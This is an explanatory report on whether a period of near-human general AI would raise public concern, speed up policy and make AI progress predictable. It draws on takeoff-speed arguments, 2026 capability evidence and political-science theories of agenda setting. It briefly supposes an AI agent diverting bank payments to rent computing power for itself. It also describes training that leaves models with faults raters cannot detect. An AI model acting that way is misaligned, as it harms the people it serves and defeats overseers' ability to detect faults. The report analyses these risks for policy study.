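# Would a period of near-human general AI raise public attention, prompt earlier policy and make AI progress more predictable?

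## What the question asks and how close 2026 comes to it

Near-human general AI is artificial intelligence that performs about as well as human professionals across a broad range of skills, without far exceeding them. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability in almost all areas. If near-human AI arrives first, the time between the two is the near-human period. Some writers on AI safety expect the public to take the risks seriously during this period, governments to legislate earlier, and researchers to predict progress more accurately. Others expect people to get used to the machines, governments to respond late or badly, and progress to become harder to predict.

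How long the period lasts depends on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI. In *Strategic considerations about different speeds of AI takeoff*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2014) measured that speed by the time between the first near-human system and the first that far exceeds people in almost all areas. A fast takeoff takes days, weeks or months, and a slow one takes years or decades. *Takeoff*, a textbook chapter from the French AI safety centre CeSIA, distinguishes timelines, which concern when advanced AI arrives, from takeoff, which concerns what happens afterwards. Somebody can therefore expect near-human AI next year and still expect a slow takeoff.

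*Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018) distinguishes a breakthrough inside a small group from an acceleration spread across a large firm or the wider economy. Christiano thought the second, a slow takeoff, was more likely, because somebody will work out how to build a slightly worse version of a very powerful system before anybody builds the system itself. But the slightly worse version would already transform economic growth and military power, so the word "slow" can mislead, and a slow takeoff could still be a violent few years. By November 2026, in the lectures that appeared as *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026), Christiano expected much faster gains within a year or two, as AI begins to automate AI research.

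The period could also be short without any single system getting much cleverer. Tim Genewein of Google DeepMind argues that running human-level systems faster and in greater numbers might be enough for some forms of superintelligence, according to the Russian-language article *Что будет после AGI* (2026), which summarises his essay. He sets the threshold for superintelligence at consistently beating large teams of specialists at tasks that take people years. His more cautious estimate is that the number of AI agents the world can run at once could grow more than a thousandfold by 2030, but he does not think scale guarantees every ability superintelligence would need.

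### Three claims that can come apart

The hopeful view combines three claims about a near-human period. First, the risks of advanced AI would rise towards the top of public concerns. Second, governments would adopt measures earlier than they otherwise would, with time to spare before superintelligence. Third, the next steps in AI would become easier to predict, because people could study systems that resemble the coming ones. Cotton-Barratt and Ord made versions of the first and third claims, writing of wide societal support and better-targeted safety research, but they did not write about laws.

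Any of these three claims can be true while the others are false. Voters may be alarmed while their legislature is deadlocked, or officials may regulate on expert advice while voters focus on other issues, such as rent. Progress may follow a smooth curve that only a few hundred specialists know about and can extrapolate. The claims about attention and predictability even conflict to some degree, because predictable progress produces few surprises, and surprises often draw public attention.

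### What has to happen between ability and effect

More public attention and earlier policy both need a chain of conditions to hold:

1. AI systems have the ability.
2. People outside the laboratories see it.
3. They connect it with risk.
4. They rank that risk above other issues.
5. Governments act.
6. The action is apt, so that it addresses the actual danger.
7. It takes effect in time.

The claim about attention requires the first four conditions. The usual claim about policy requires all seven, although governments can sometimes act without the fourth, when there is little public pressure. Even if each condition is likely, all of them together may not be. Suppose, for illustration, that each has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones hold. The first four would then all hold about 41% of the time, and all seven about 21%.

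Ordinary users encountered more capable AI in 2026, but companies can keep their strongest systems to themselves for months, so voters who judge AI by the products on their phones are judging older, weaker systems. Shivam (2026), in *AI in 2026*, describes agents, AI systems that carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, moving onto phones, where Google's Gemini could order food and book rides across apps. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that unreleased internal models were behind the gains. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

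Two processes affect the third link in opposite directions. A warning shot is an event that convinces many people that a larger danger is real, usually by doing harm short of catastrophe. It can lead people to connect AI's abilities with its risks within a week. Acclimation weakens that connection, because when change comes in small steps, people get used to each one and no step prompts a reaction.

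The fourth link depends on the difference between concern and salience. Concern is how worried people say they are about an issue when asked. Salience is how high the issue ranks among everything they care about, which shows in what they name unprompted or vote on. A resident may well say she is very worried about her town's hundred-year-old water pipes, but name parking when asked what the council should fix first. Her concern is real, but no councillor will lose a seat over it. Worry about AI could likewise grow without affecting politics.

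The response lag measures the last link. It is the time from first recognising a problem to adopting a policy that changes what developers do. How long a lag is tolerable depends on takeoff speed. Four years of committee work would be acceptable in a twenty-year takeoff but too late in an eight-month one.

### Whether the near-human period has already begun

Much of the evidence that AI has come close to human level by 2026 is based on the time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system can complete with a stated reliability. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, times them, runs AI agents on the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses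 50%. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam reads METR's chart as showing the stricter 80% horizon rising from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026. When METR added that model, it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Some abilities still showed exponential improvement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

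AI models are also now scoring near the maximum on hard tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model, released in September 2026, scored 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the hardest tier of a set of advanced mathematics problems. In another test, ARC-AGI-3, an agent must explore an unfamiliar environment and work out the goal without instructions. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, wrote that Astra beat the human baseline for efficient action on 96% of levels and was effectively at human parity. Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof he had produced with Anthropic's model Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Inc. Russia reported that Andrew Sutherland of MIT had finished a series of technical checks by 27 November and that the proof had passed all the main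 ones, though the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million-dollar prize for the problem, had not yet recognised it as solved. If the proof stands, "near-human" understates what AI can contribute to mathematics.

AI companies also report that their systems now do some of the companies' own research. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built what it calls an automated research intern. Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* reports that OpenAI uses the term for a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI caused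 most of the speed-up by October 2026. But the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose analysis Naam cites, find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

The agents still resemble interns, though. People at OpenAI still decide what needs doing and give the agents bounded pieces of it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026). In November, a second *Research acceleration* post (2026) from OpenAI updated the agents' estimated success rates. By October, agents working alone succeeded at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight, up from 13%. Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved monitoring a training run and 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models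 to users. According to the Russian-language report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the researchers OpenAI asked credited people with most of the key ideas behind its newest models. One specialist in pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, thought he was still better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, but was not at all sure that this would last.

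AI looks less capable when it has to succeed more often. Naam calculates that the real tasks AI completes four times in five take people about nine minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure upwards for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's human testers are new to a task, as a new hire would be, and an insider might do the same work up to ten times faster. Even if insiders are ten times faster, the benchmarks still overstate real performance three- or fourfold. METR itself warns against treating an eight-hour horizon as eight hours of a professional's ordinary work, because its tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria and require no dealings with other people.

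The other weakness is judgment. In METR's November update, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own daily work, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met its standard for an employee. The six included the two leaders on Epoch's general capability index, both newer than September's GPT-6 Astra. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi, who follows these releases closely, says GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wants.

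### The answer depends on the definition

After the September release, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought so too. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man named a definition or a test. Even on ARC-AGI-3, the test OpenAI likes to cite, Astra's score depends on the software used to run it. The model scored 99.9% with software that preserves its reasoning from one step to the next, and 62.7% with the standard software that ARC Prize uses for every developer's models. The higher score may better reflect how people use the product, but the lower one is the fair comparison with other models. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI based on either score. According to the software firm MindStudio, the ARC Prize team cautioned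 that saturating the benchmark does not prove general intelligence.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and practised forecasters, set a much higher bar in its June 2026 report *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The report counts AI as AGI once it outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. No AI available in December 2026 comes near that. Hong's result is enough to rule out the models she tested, because they fell below the employee standard at one research organisation and AGI requires outperforming top professionals in every such occupation.

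The word "every" in that definition makes the weakest skill decisive, whereas "across a broad range of skills" leaves room for gaps. Because AI's abilities are so uneven, a system that meets the institute's standard in its worst occupation will probably far surpass people in its best ones. Under this strict definition, there might never be a near-human period. AI might instead spend a long time with some abilities far above the human level and others below it, and then become something close to superintelligence. Under the looser definition, the period has arguably begun, at least for mathematics and a good deal of programming.

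The three claims depend less on whether AI is called near-human than on whether people can see it doing work that used to need a professional, and in 2026 they can. The year is therefore at least a partial test, though on attention and policy a positive result would be stronger evidence than a negative one. If attention and policy shifted, they did so in response to AI that still falls short of a competent employee in many jobs, which supports the hopeful view. If they did not, defenders of that view can reply that near-human AI had not yet arrived, though this reply gets harder to sustain with each release. The claim about predictability can also be checked, because forecasters made dated predictions about these systems before anyone had built them.

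## Arguments over whether people would notice and care

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to alarm the public because people would see that far more capable AI was close. They found it easy to imagine that support for AI safety would match or exceed support for work on climate change, and that safety research would grow to perhaps hundreds of times everything done before. Some research has to happen in sequence because each result builds on the last, so researchers who join late cannot fully make up for a late start, however many there are. They thought the amount of new work would probably outweigh that problem, and a slower takeoff would also leave more time for sequential work.

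They also argued that safety researchers should concentrate on fast takeoffs, because many other people would work on the problem during a slow one. If those people never arrive, following this advice would leave slow takeoffs neglected too.

The argument depends on several separate steps. People have to see near-human AI as a sign that something far more capable is coming soon. They have to respond by worrying about safety, when they could just as easily buy shares in the company that built it. The worry has to spread well beyond specialists and then bring money and competent people into safety research. Cotton-Barratt and Ord offered no survey or historical case for any of these steps.

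Their two predictions also differ greatly in scale. If, for illustration, 50 people worked full time on AI safety when they wrote, a 200-fold increase would bring the total to 10,000, which is fewer than some universities employ. A few rich donors and the AI companies could fund that without most voters ever thinking about the subject. Public support comparable to that for action on climate change would require many millions of people to care. Growth in safety research is therefore weak evidence that the public has started to notice.

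Slowness and imminence are also somewhat in tension. A thirty-year takeoff would give society the most time to respond, but superintelligence would not look imminent for most of those years. An eighteen-month takeoff would feel urgent but leave little time for the urgency to spread. The argument is strongest for takeoffs between these lengths, and only if people can tell roughly which kind of takeoff they are in.

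### The fire-alarm argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued in 2017 that no development in AI will prove the danger so clearly that everybody knows it has become acceptable to be frightened (described in Grace, 2021, *Beyond fire alarms*). He called such a development a fire alarm, basing the comparison on a well-known psychology experiment.

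In *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), Latane and Darley studied how people respond to a possible emergency when others are present. According to a psychology textbook from Central New Mexico Community College, participants filled in a questionnaire in a small room, either alone or with two other people. After a few minutes, the experimenters began releasing white smoke through a wall vent and watched through a one-way mirror as it thickened and filled the room.

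Of the people who were alone, 75% reported the smoke. When participants were with two actors told to stay calm, 10% reported it. In a third version, all three people were genuine participants, and someone reported the smoke in only three of the eight groups.

If each person in a group of three had independently had the same 75% chance of reporting the smoke as a person alone, at least one member would have reported it in about 98% of groups (1 − 0.25³). Someone reported it in only 38% of groups, the rate expected if each person had about a 15% chance of acting. Eight groups is a small sample, but the gap is too large to attribute to chance.

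Part of the delay arose because people in groups noticed the smoke later. Grace notes that people on their own typically noticed it within five seconds, while the first person in a group took about 20. Latané and Darley thought people in company kept their eyes on their own work to avoid staring. But slower noticing explains only about 15 seconds of the delay. Afterwards, those who had stayed put said they had decided it was not a fire. They suggested steam, vapour from the air conditioning or artificial smog, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all claimed to have paid little attention to the others.

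Yudkowsky attributes this to embarrassment. Nobody wants to look panicky, so each person tries to seem calm while checking the others, who are doing the same. Everyone hears a fire alarm and knows that everyone else hears it, and this common knowledge lets people leave without embarrassment. He points out that most alarms are false, which makes an alarm weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. People still leave when they hear one, and he concludes that an alarm mainly makes it socially acceptable to leave.

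Latané and Darley favoured a slightly different explanation, in which people see others looking relaxed and conclude that there is no danger. In the case of AI, if voters are privately frightened but embarrassed to admit it, a few respected people speaking up could quickly lead many others to voice their concern, whereas voters who have seen others looking calm and concluded that things are fine would first have to be persuaded that they are not. An earlier experiment by the same psychologists suggests that embarrassment is not the whole explanation. Participants who heard someone in another room having what sounded like a seizure were slower to help when they believed others could hear it too, even though nobody could see how they reacted.

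The smoke-filled room experiment may also exaggerate how passive crowds are. Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular beliefs, quotes a cross-national study of video footage that found bystanders usually intervene in real public fights, and that someone is more likely to help when more people are present. But a fight is easy to recognise, while smoke from a vent could have several explanations. Both results could be true if groups become passive mainly when the signs are ambiguous, and the signs of AI progress are much more like the smoke than the fight.

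Yudkowsky had two main reasons for thinking it would stay ambiguous. One is that people can always dismiss a milestone by saying the task was easier than it looked. When IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about computers, but also that winning at chess doesn't require general intelligence. This discounting is often fair, because machines will tend to master first the impressive tasks whose difficulty people had most overestimated, but it also means that no single success resolves much of the ambiguity.

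The other reason is that experts judge how far off a technology is by how hard their own work feels, and work at the frontier always feels hard. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that people would not fly for fifty years, and they flew in 1903. In 1939 Enrico Fermi thought a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was only a remote possibility, and three years later he ran one. But these two examples were chosen because they are striking, so they cannot show how often experts are wrong in either direction. AI also has a long record of experts who expected success decades too early.

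The disagreement in 2026 over whether AGI had arrived supports the claim about milestones fairly well. Grace also reads Yudkowsky as expecting the situation to look much the same until AGI arrives, an expectation that is harder to defend. Sceptics could reasonably say in 2017 that no machine could hold a sensible conversation, but today they have to argue from unreliable performance on long assignments.

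### Grace's reply

Grace, who helped run a large survey of machine-learning researchers, doubts that fire alarms work this way even for fires. She describes a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment in which an alarm also rang. The person who was alone jumped up to investigate, while those sitting with calm actors stayed where they were. The researchers never wrote up the rerun, so it is better treated as a demonstration than a finding. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited until a person in a vest told them to go, then left promptly. She also cites the 1979 fire at a Woolworths store in Manchester, which killed ten people, all in the restaurant. Witnesses recalled diners who wanted to finish their meals.

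Grace thinks fire alarms help in several ordinary ways. They wake people, make an unbearable noise, and often come with an authority who will make trouble for anyone who stays. They also give people something to point to, so that someone who wants to leave doesn't have to rely on her own sense of smell and risk looking foolish. There is already evidence about AI that people can point to in this way. In 2021, Grace mentioned programs that could write code and her survey's finding that the median researcher gave about a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

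Grace thinks people usually come to agree about a danger by talking. One person casually asks whether anybody else can smell something. Another says perhaps. A third gets up to look, and if he comes back worried, the next remark is less casual. Embarrassment slows this down but doesn't stop it, and each person who takes the risk of speaking makes it less risky for the next. The public controversy over recombinant DNA, in which scientists join genetic material from different organisms, began with a few worried researchers, and others opposed them up to the 1975 Asilomar conference on safety. Concern about the ozone layer also started with a small group, before a 1976 report from the US National Academy of Sciences found strong evidence for their theory. Grace knows of no single alarm in either case.

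This process can be very sensitive to small differences. In a smoky room of ten people, suppose the first will leave unprompted, the second once one person has gone, the third once two have gone, and so on. All ten will leave. If the second person instead waits until two people have gone, only the first will leave, even though the two groups are almost equally nervous. Public concern about AI could spread or stall because of similarly small differences, so it would be hard to predict from how worried individuals are.

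Once a worried group exists, its members approve of each other's concern and stop minding what outsiders think, and newcomers can join without feeling out of place. Grace suspects that this is why people express so much fear loudly in public, which would be strange if fear were simply shameful. However, the worry may become associated with one political side and put the other side off. She thinks something like this happened with climate change.

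Grace concedes that social pressure probably makes groups less cautious than they should be, and that the usual process of escalation is not obviously adequate. She suspects that people will act together too late on AI. She disagrees with Yudkowsky about how concern spreads, but is not much more optimistic about the outcome.

Like Yudkowsky, Grace does not expect a single AI result to convince everybody. But people have often become worried without common knowledge or a decisive event, so Yudkowsky is wrong to infer that the public cannot act without such an alarm. Concern that spreads through conversation may still build too slowly for a short takeoff.

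The threshold for an alarm is also a matter of choice. *AI fire alarm scenarios*, a forum post that discusses Grace's reply, counts anything that makes 90% of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, who wrote a book on aligning AI with human values, did at the time. That would fall well short of convincing the public. The post still gives a 25% chance that there will be neither an alarm nor an interesting explanation for its absence, though its author says the numbers are made up.

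Grace adds that somebody had to build the fire alarm. Engineers chose how much smoke should set it off, and managers decided in advance that everyone would then go outside. People could likewise agree on a measurable threshold for AI, and a response, before any system reaches it and while nobody would be embarrassed to be cautious. On this view, a near-human period is more likely to get attention if institutions have already said what they will treat as alarming.

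### Why more contact with AI may not mean more alarm

Grace's model depends on evidence continuing to accumulate and people continuing to react to it. But people may react less as they get used to AI. If it spreads gradually through offices, schools and phones, and nothing terrible happens, they may come to see the old warnings as alarmist. They may also come to rely on it, which would make them less willing to hear that it is dangerous.

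Becoming less worried as AI systems are released without obvious harm can be reasonable. Suppose someone gives even odds that advanced AI is dangerous, and believes that if it is, each new release has a 20% chance of doing obvious harm. After five harmless releases, she should lower her estimate from 50% to about 25%. But suppose she thinks the danger starts only when AI can outwit the people supervising it, and no released system can do that yet. She would then expect harmless releases whether or not advanced AI is dangerous, so her estimate should stay at 50%. Much of the disagreement about acclimation is over whether today's systems are informative about superintelligence, and therefore whether a decade without obvious harm should reassure people.

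People do not inevitably get used to a risky technology, however. They have lived with nuclear power stations for decades and still expect extensive precautions. Some writers also warn of "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to predict that others will do nothing about a danger they can plainly see coming. And the steps seem small only to people who follow every release. Someone who tried a chatbot in 2023, found it unreliable and next used one in 2026 would experience three years of progress as a single jump.

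Another objection is that the public may see little evidence of danger, because companies have strong reasons to remove the faults that customers notice. A common way to do this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to produce answers that people rate highly. This rewards good behaviour, but also bad behaviour that raters cannot recognise. Suppose a model has 100 faults and its testers can detect 70 of them. If the developers fix all 70, the model appears to have no faults, but it still has 30 that people are bad at spotting. A near-human system could therefore look more trustworthy each year without becoming safe, and the public would see less reason to worry even as the stakes rose.

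Social media users learned from daily use that their feeds were optimised for clicks at their expense. Optimists about a slow takeoff reasonably argue that hundreds of millions of people using AI systems with similar faults should learn similar lessons, and that small accidents would teach them more. Sceptics reply that companies adjusted the feeds once people complained, which removed the evidence of the problem. Harms that no single user could see from their own screen, such as everyone in a group gradually hearing the same views, lasted longer.

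Hidden faults are much less of an obstacle when AI draws attention through its abilities, because people can be unsettled by a machine that does their job well without seeing it malfunction. They might then worry a great deal about wages and very little about losing control of AI, so attention would rise without being focused on the risk Cotton-Barratt and Ord had in mind.

Even an obvious accident may teach people little if they don't understand what it means. Suppose an AI agent handling a bank's payments starts diverting small sums to rent more computing power for itself. The bank reports a software fault, the police suspect an employee, and newspapers write about weak passwords. By the time investigators identify the agent six months later, most readers already think of the case as bank fraud, and the next one like it surprises them less.

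Some campaigners for a pause in AI development conclude that a warning shot works only on people who already know what sort of event would count as evidence of danger, recognise it quickly when it comes, and have some idea of what to do next. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 shocked people who had firm views about what computers could not do with language, but many others found it entertaining and carried on as before.

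This is a strong objection to waiting for an accident to persuade people. It is weaker as an argument that accidents will achieve nothing, because a shock can give a small number of prepared officials and advocates a chance to change policy while most of the public remains confused. The near-human period could also prepare people to understand a warning. Someone who has watched an agent book travel and answer her email already partly understands how one could misuse a bank account. But the same experience makes the misuse less surprising, which dulls people's reaction to the warning.

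### Grading the near-human period as a warning shot

In 2026, AI governance researchers proposed eight criteria for judging whether an event would work as a warning shot. The event has to be likely to happen, and early enough for people to prevent something worse. It should affect people viscerally and be sudden enough to give them a shared moment. It should also be unexpected, because an event that fits people's existing beliefs gives them no reason to revise them. People must attribute it to AI, correctly or not. It must cause a backlash against further AI development, and a workable response must be available, with advocates ready to push for it.

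Two cyberattacks show that an attack's visceral effect on the public can differ greatly from its technical seriousness. In 2015 attackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 criminals attacked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States. They never touched the pipeline's controls, but many Americans noticed because the company shut the pipeline down and drivers queued for petrol.

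The criteria are for single events, but they can also help in judging a whole period. The grades below are this report's own judgement, not part of the 2026 proposal.

| Criterion | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | Pass, with a caveat | The period has arguably begun in mathematics and programming. Under a strict definition it may never occur. |
| Timely | Uncertain | It precedes superintelligence by definition, but it could last months or decades. |
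| Visceral | Uncertain | Losing work to a machine is a strong experience. A higher score on a mathematics test is not. |
| Sudden | Fail | Ability arrives over many releases and in some skills long before others. |
| Unexpected | Uncertain | Companies announce their goals years ahead, but many people do not follow or believe the announcements. |
| Attributed to AI | Pass | Nobody doubts that a chatbot's abilities come from AI, although the cause of a particular redundancy may be unclear. |
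| Causing backlash | Uncertain | The abilities that frighten some people make others want to buy the product. |
| Response available | Uncertain | This depends on the preparation of officials and advocates more than on the period itself. |

The failure to meet the suddenness criterion matters most because it also weakens related criteria. When change is gradual, people have time to adjust their expectations, so each step is less surprising and usually less visceral. The other serious doubt concerns backlash. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's argument depends on people seeing near-human AI as a reason for caution, but a government that sees the same system may conclude that it needs a better one before its rivals have it.

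Many disasters would have almost the opposite profile. A pandemic engineered with AI's help would be sudden and visceral, but investigators might never establish AI's role, just as scientists still dispute where COVID-19 came from. Governments might even respond by spending more on AI for vaccine research. A long near-human period could make it easier to trace a disaster to AI, because people would already know what the systems can do. It would do less to make them want to slow development, since by then many would be using the same systems at work.

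## Arguments over whether attention would become policy in time

Even if a period of near-human AI alarms the public, governments might not act on that alarm. Many people in AI safety expect them to do too little. Since 2016, some others in the field have attributed part of this pessimism to sleepwalk bias, the tendency to underestimate how hard others will work to prevent a disaster. Marx, for example, expected the ruling classes to do nothing to prevent a bloody revolution, and later forecasters expected the world to run short of resources or computers to fail en masse at the start of 2000. People acted to prevent these catastrophes, some of which might have happened otherwise.

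Two habits could produce the bias. Forecasters extend trend lines because that is easier than working out how millions of people will respond to them. They also confuse predicting what will happen with warning what will happen if nobody acts. Suppose an engineer thinks a dam has a 40% chance of failing if the town leaves it alone, but also a 70% chance of being repaired, which would remove three-quarters of the risk. She can warn of a 40% risk if nothing is done, but she should predict about a 19% chance of failure. If half of those repairs would come too late to help, she should predict about 30%. The size of the bias therefore depends on how quickly people act, and it would be smaller if the near-human period were short.

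Sleepwalk bias was proposed as only one reason to be less pessimistic, and stronger reasons for pessimism could outweigh it. The cartoonist Scott Adams went further and claimed that humanity avoids every slow-moving disaster it can see coming. His examples include nuclear war, which the world has escaped after several close calls and arguably with a good deal of luck. Critics cite the Second World War and the ruin of major fisheries, which many people saw coming. Neither list is strong evidence, because each side picked its own cases. A fair test would check how a representative sample of old warnings turned out, though even that sample could not include a disaster that killed everyone.

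People are more likely to act on a danger when they see it early and can do something about it. A gradual near-human period might let them see it early, but whether they could do anything about it would depend on how legislatures work.

### How attention turns into law

The political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* offers an explanation of why a problem can worry a government for years without producing a law. It describes three streams that run largely independently. The problem stream consists of conditions that officials have come to see as needing attention because of statistics, accidents or complaints. The policy stream consists of proposals that specialists draft and argue over, often long before any minister asks for one. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. A policy window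 opens when the three come together, and DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis describe it as an often fleeting opportunity. They say Kingdon designed the framework for situations where people can think about the same problem in more than one way. AI fits that description well, since ministers may disagree over whether to treat it as a threat to jobs or as a weapon.

Someone has to join the streams, and Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) distinguishes visible ones, such as lobbyists and advocates, from hidden ones, such as analysts and academics. They need a proposal before the window opens, because once attention suddenly shifts to a problem, it is too late to produce a new solution (Cairney, 2017, *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*). A good proposal is not enough by itself. Cairney and Zahariadis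 (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that attention can shift dramatically while policy hardly changes, because policymakers must be both willing and able to solve the problem.

This makes the length of the near-human period a poor guide to the time available for lawmaking. A ten-year period with two windows of three months each would offer six usable months, or 5% of the total. A two-year period that began just after an election fought over AI might offer more. Between windows, policy in an area can go unchanged for a long time under what political scientists call a policy monopoly, in which a small group of officials, experts and companies controls how others understand the issue. Brookings treats such monopolies as a gap in Kingdon's account, which is better at explaining why change comes than why it usually doesn't.

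Disasters can break a policy monopoly. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article, defines focusing events as sudden, rare and harmful events that can expose present and possible future harms and mobilise people to demand a response. Birkland's *After Disaster* compares the politics that followed earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and reports both successes and failures. His article *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998) attributes part of the variation to how interested groups are organised. After an event, some groups try to expand the issue and others try to contain it.

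After an AI accident, safety campaigners and unions would probably describe it as a symptom of the whole industry, while the developer would blame one badly configured system. Campaigners against superintelligence have an extra difficulty because nobody has yet suffered the harm they most fear, whereas fishermen who lose their income after an oil spill can testify about it. But an accident that changes no law may still contribute to a later change in policy. Some research on disasters and the US Congress suggests that policy change can follow a series of events, with advocates reusing arguments they made after earlier ones.

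Attention then has to last. Downs (1972), in *Up and down with ecology*, argued that American public attention to most domestic problems moves through five stages. In the first, experts may be alarmed but the public has barely noticed the problem, even though conditions are usually worse than they will be later. Then a dramatic event, or something else, makes the public alarmed about the problem and enthusiastic about how quickly society can fix it. In the third stage, people learn what a solution would cost and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit millions of them. In the fourth, interest declines as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid thinking about the problem, others get bored, and another issue starts to cause alarm. In the last stage, the problem gets less attention for a long time, with occasional revivals of interest.

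Downs thought that only some problems go through this cycle, and that those tend to have three features. The problem hurts a minority, usually under 15% of the population, much more than it hurts most people. The arrangements that cause the suffering also benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problem is not exciting in itself, or no longer is. AI in 2026 almost certainly has the second feature. It has the first if the harm in question is lost work among translators or junior programmers, but the risk of losing control of AI is an odd case because it hurts almost nobody at present and would, at worst, kill everyone. AI does not yet have the third feature, since it is still exciting. If Downs was right, attention is most likely to fade once the novelty goes, which is also when the systems will be most useful to the people who might otherwise vote to restrain them.

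Downs's own example, the environment, turned out better than his cycle might suggest. Resources for the Future's *Environment an enduring concern* reviewed a decade of polls and found that few people still named pollution among the country's biggest problems, but support for protecting the environment had lasted. Downs also expected the institutions created during a surge of interest to survive it, as the Office of Economic Opportunity did after the American "War on Poverty" left the headlines.

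Governments can also act before the cycle's third stage. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), a test of Downs's idea, found that government organisational activity peaked either at the height of public concern or immediately afterwards. It also notes that a policy's costs often become apparent only after a law has passed. A legislature that acts while the public is enthusiastic can therefore pass a law before voters see its costs, although they may then want it repealed.

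| Theory | A gradual period without major incidents | A period punctuated by incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Kingdon's streams and windows | Evidence accumulates in the problem stream, but nothing forces a decision. Change waits for an election or a new leader. | Each incident may open a brief window. A law passes if a proposal is ready and politicians want it. |
| Birkland's focusing events | No event disturbs the groups that already control the issue. | Incidents put AI on the agenda. The outcome depends on which groups can expand or contain the issue. |
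| Downs's issue-attention cycle | The public may stay in the pre-problem stage, or lose interest as it learns what restraint would cost. | Interest surges and fades several times, and each surge may leave an institution behind. |

Under all three theories, a smooth near-human period looks like a weak cause of legislation. It would help mostly by giving people time to draft proposals and build alliances before something goes wrong. But the theories grew largely out of American domestic politics, and Europe is a partial exception. The European Commission proposed its AI law 19 months before ChatGPT was released, when few voters anywhere were thinking about AI.

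### Why worried governments may race

A government that takes near-human AI seriously may want more of it, because the same system that alarms ministers can also write software for the tax office and find weaknesses in a rival country's networks. Ministers will also assume that the rival has recognised these uses.

A simple game shows when fear of a rival rules out restraint. Suppose two governments each decide whether to pause. A joint pause is worth 10 to each, a joint race is worth 2, and pausing alone is worth 0. If racing alone is worth 6, because the winner might lose control of its own AI, a government should pause whenever it thinks its rival is more than one-third likely to do the same. If racing alone is worth 12, because the winner expects to keep control and dominate everybody else, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does. Much of the argument over whether national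 security favours restraint is about whether the true value of racing alone is closer to 6 or 12. Reliable inspections would help in either case, because each government could make its own pause depend on the other's.

One pessimistic view of US politics is that more attention to superintelligence would make policy worse before making it better. While Washington pays little attention, ordinary politics can still slow AI down. Once officials half understand superintelligence, they see it as a decisive weapon and treat China as the danger. Only a government that understood the technology better would see the AI itself as a threat to the country. If this is right, the hopeful view of the near-human period, which assumes that policy improves as attention grows, would fail while officials only half understood the technology, even if every poll showed growing alarm.

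On this view, one of three routes to a slowdown is public concern about everyday problems such as unemployment, deepfakes, fraud and children's safety. A long near-human period helps this route most, because AI can spread through the economy and upset more people before superintelligence arrives. Fear of extinction might play only a small part in the resulting coalition. That could be a problem, since people angry about lost jobs may be satisfied with limits on how firms use AI, and developers could keep building stronger systems in private.

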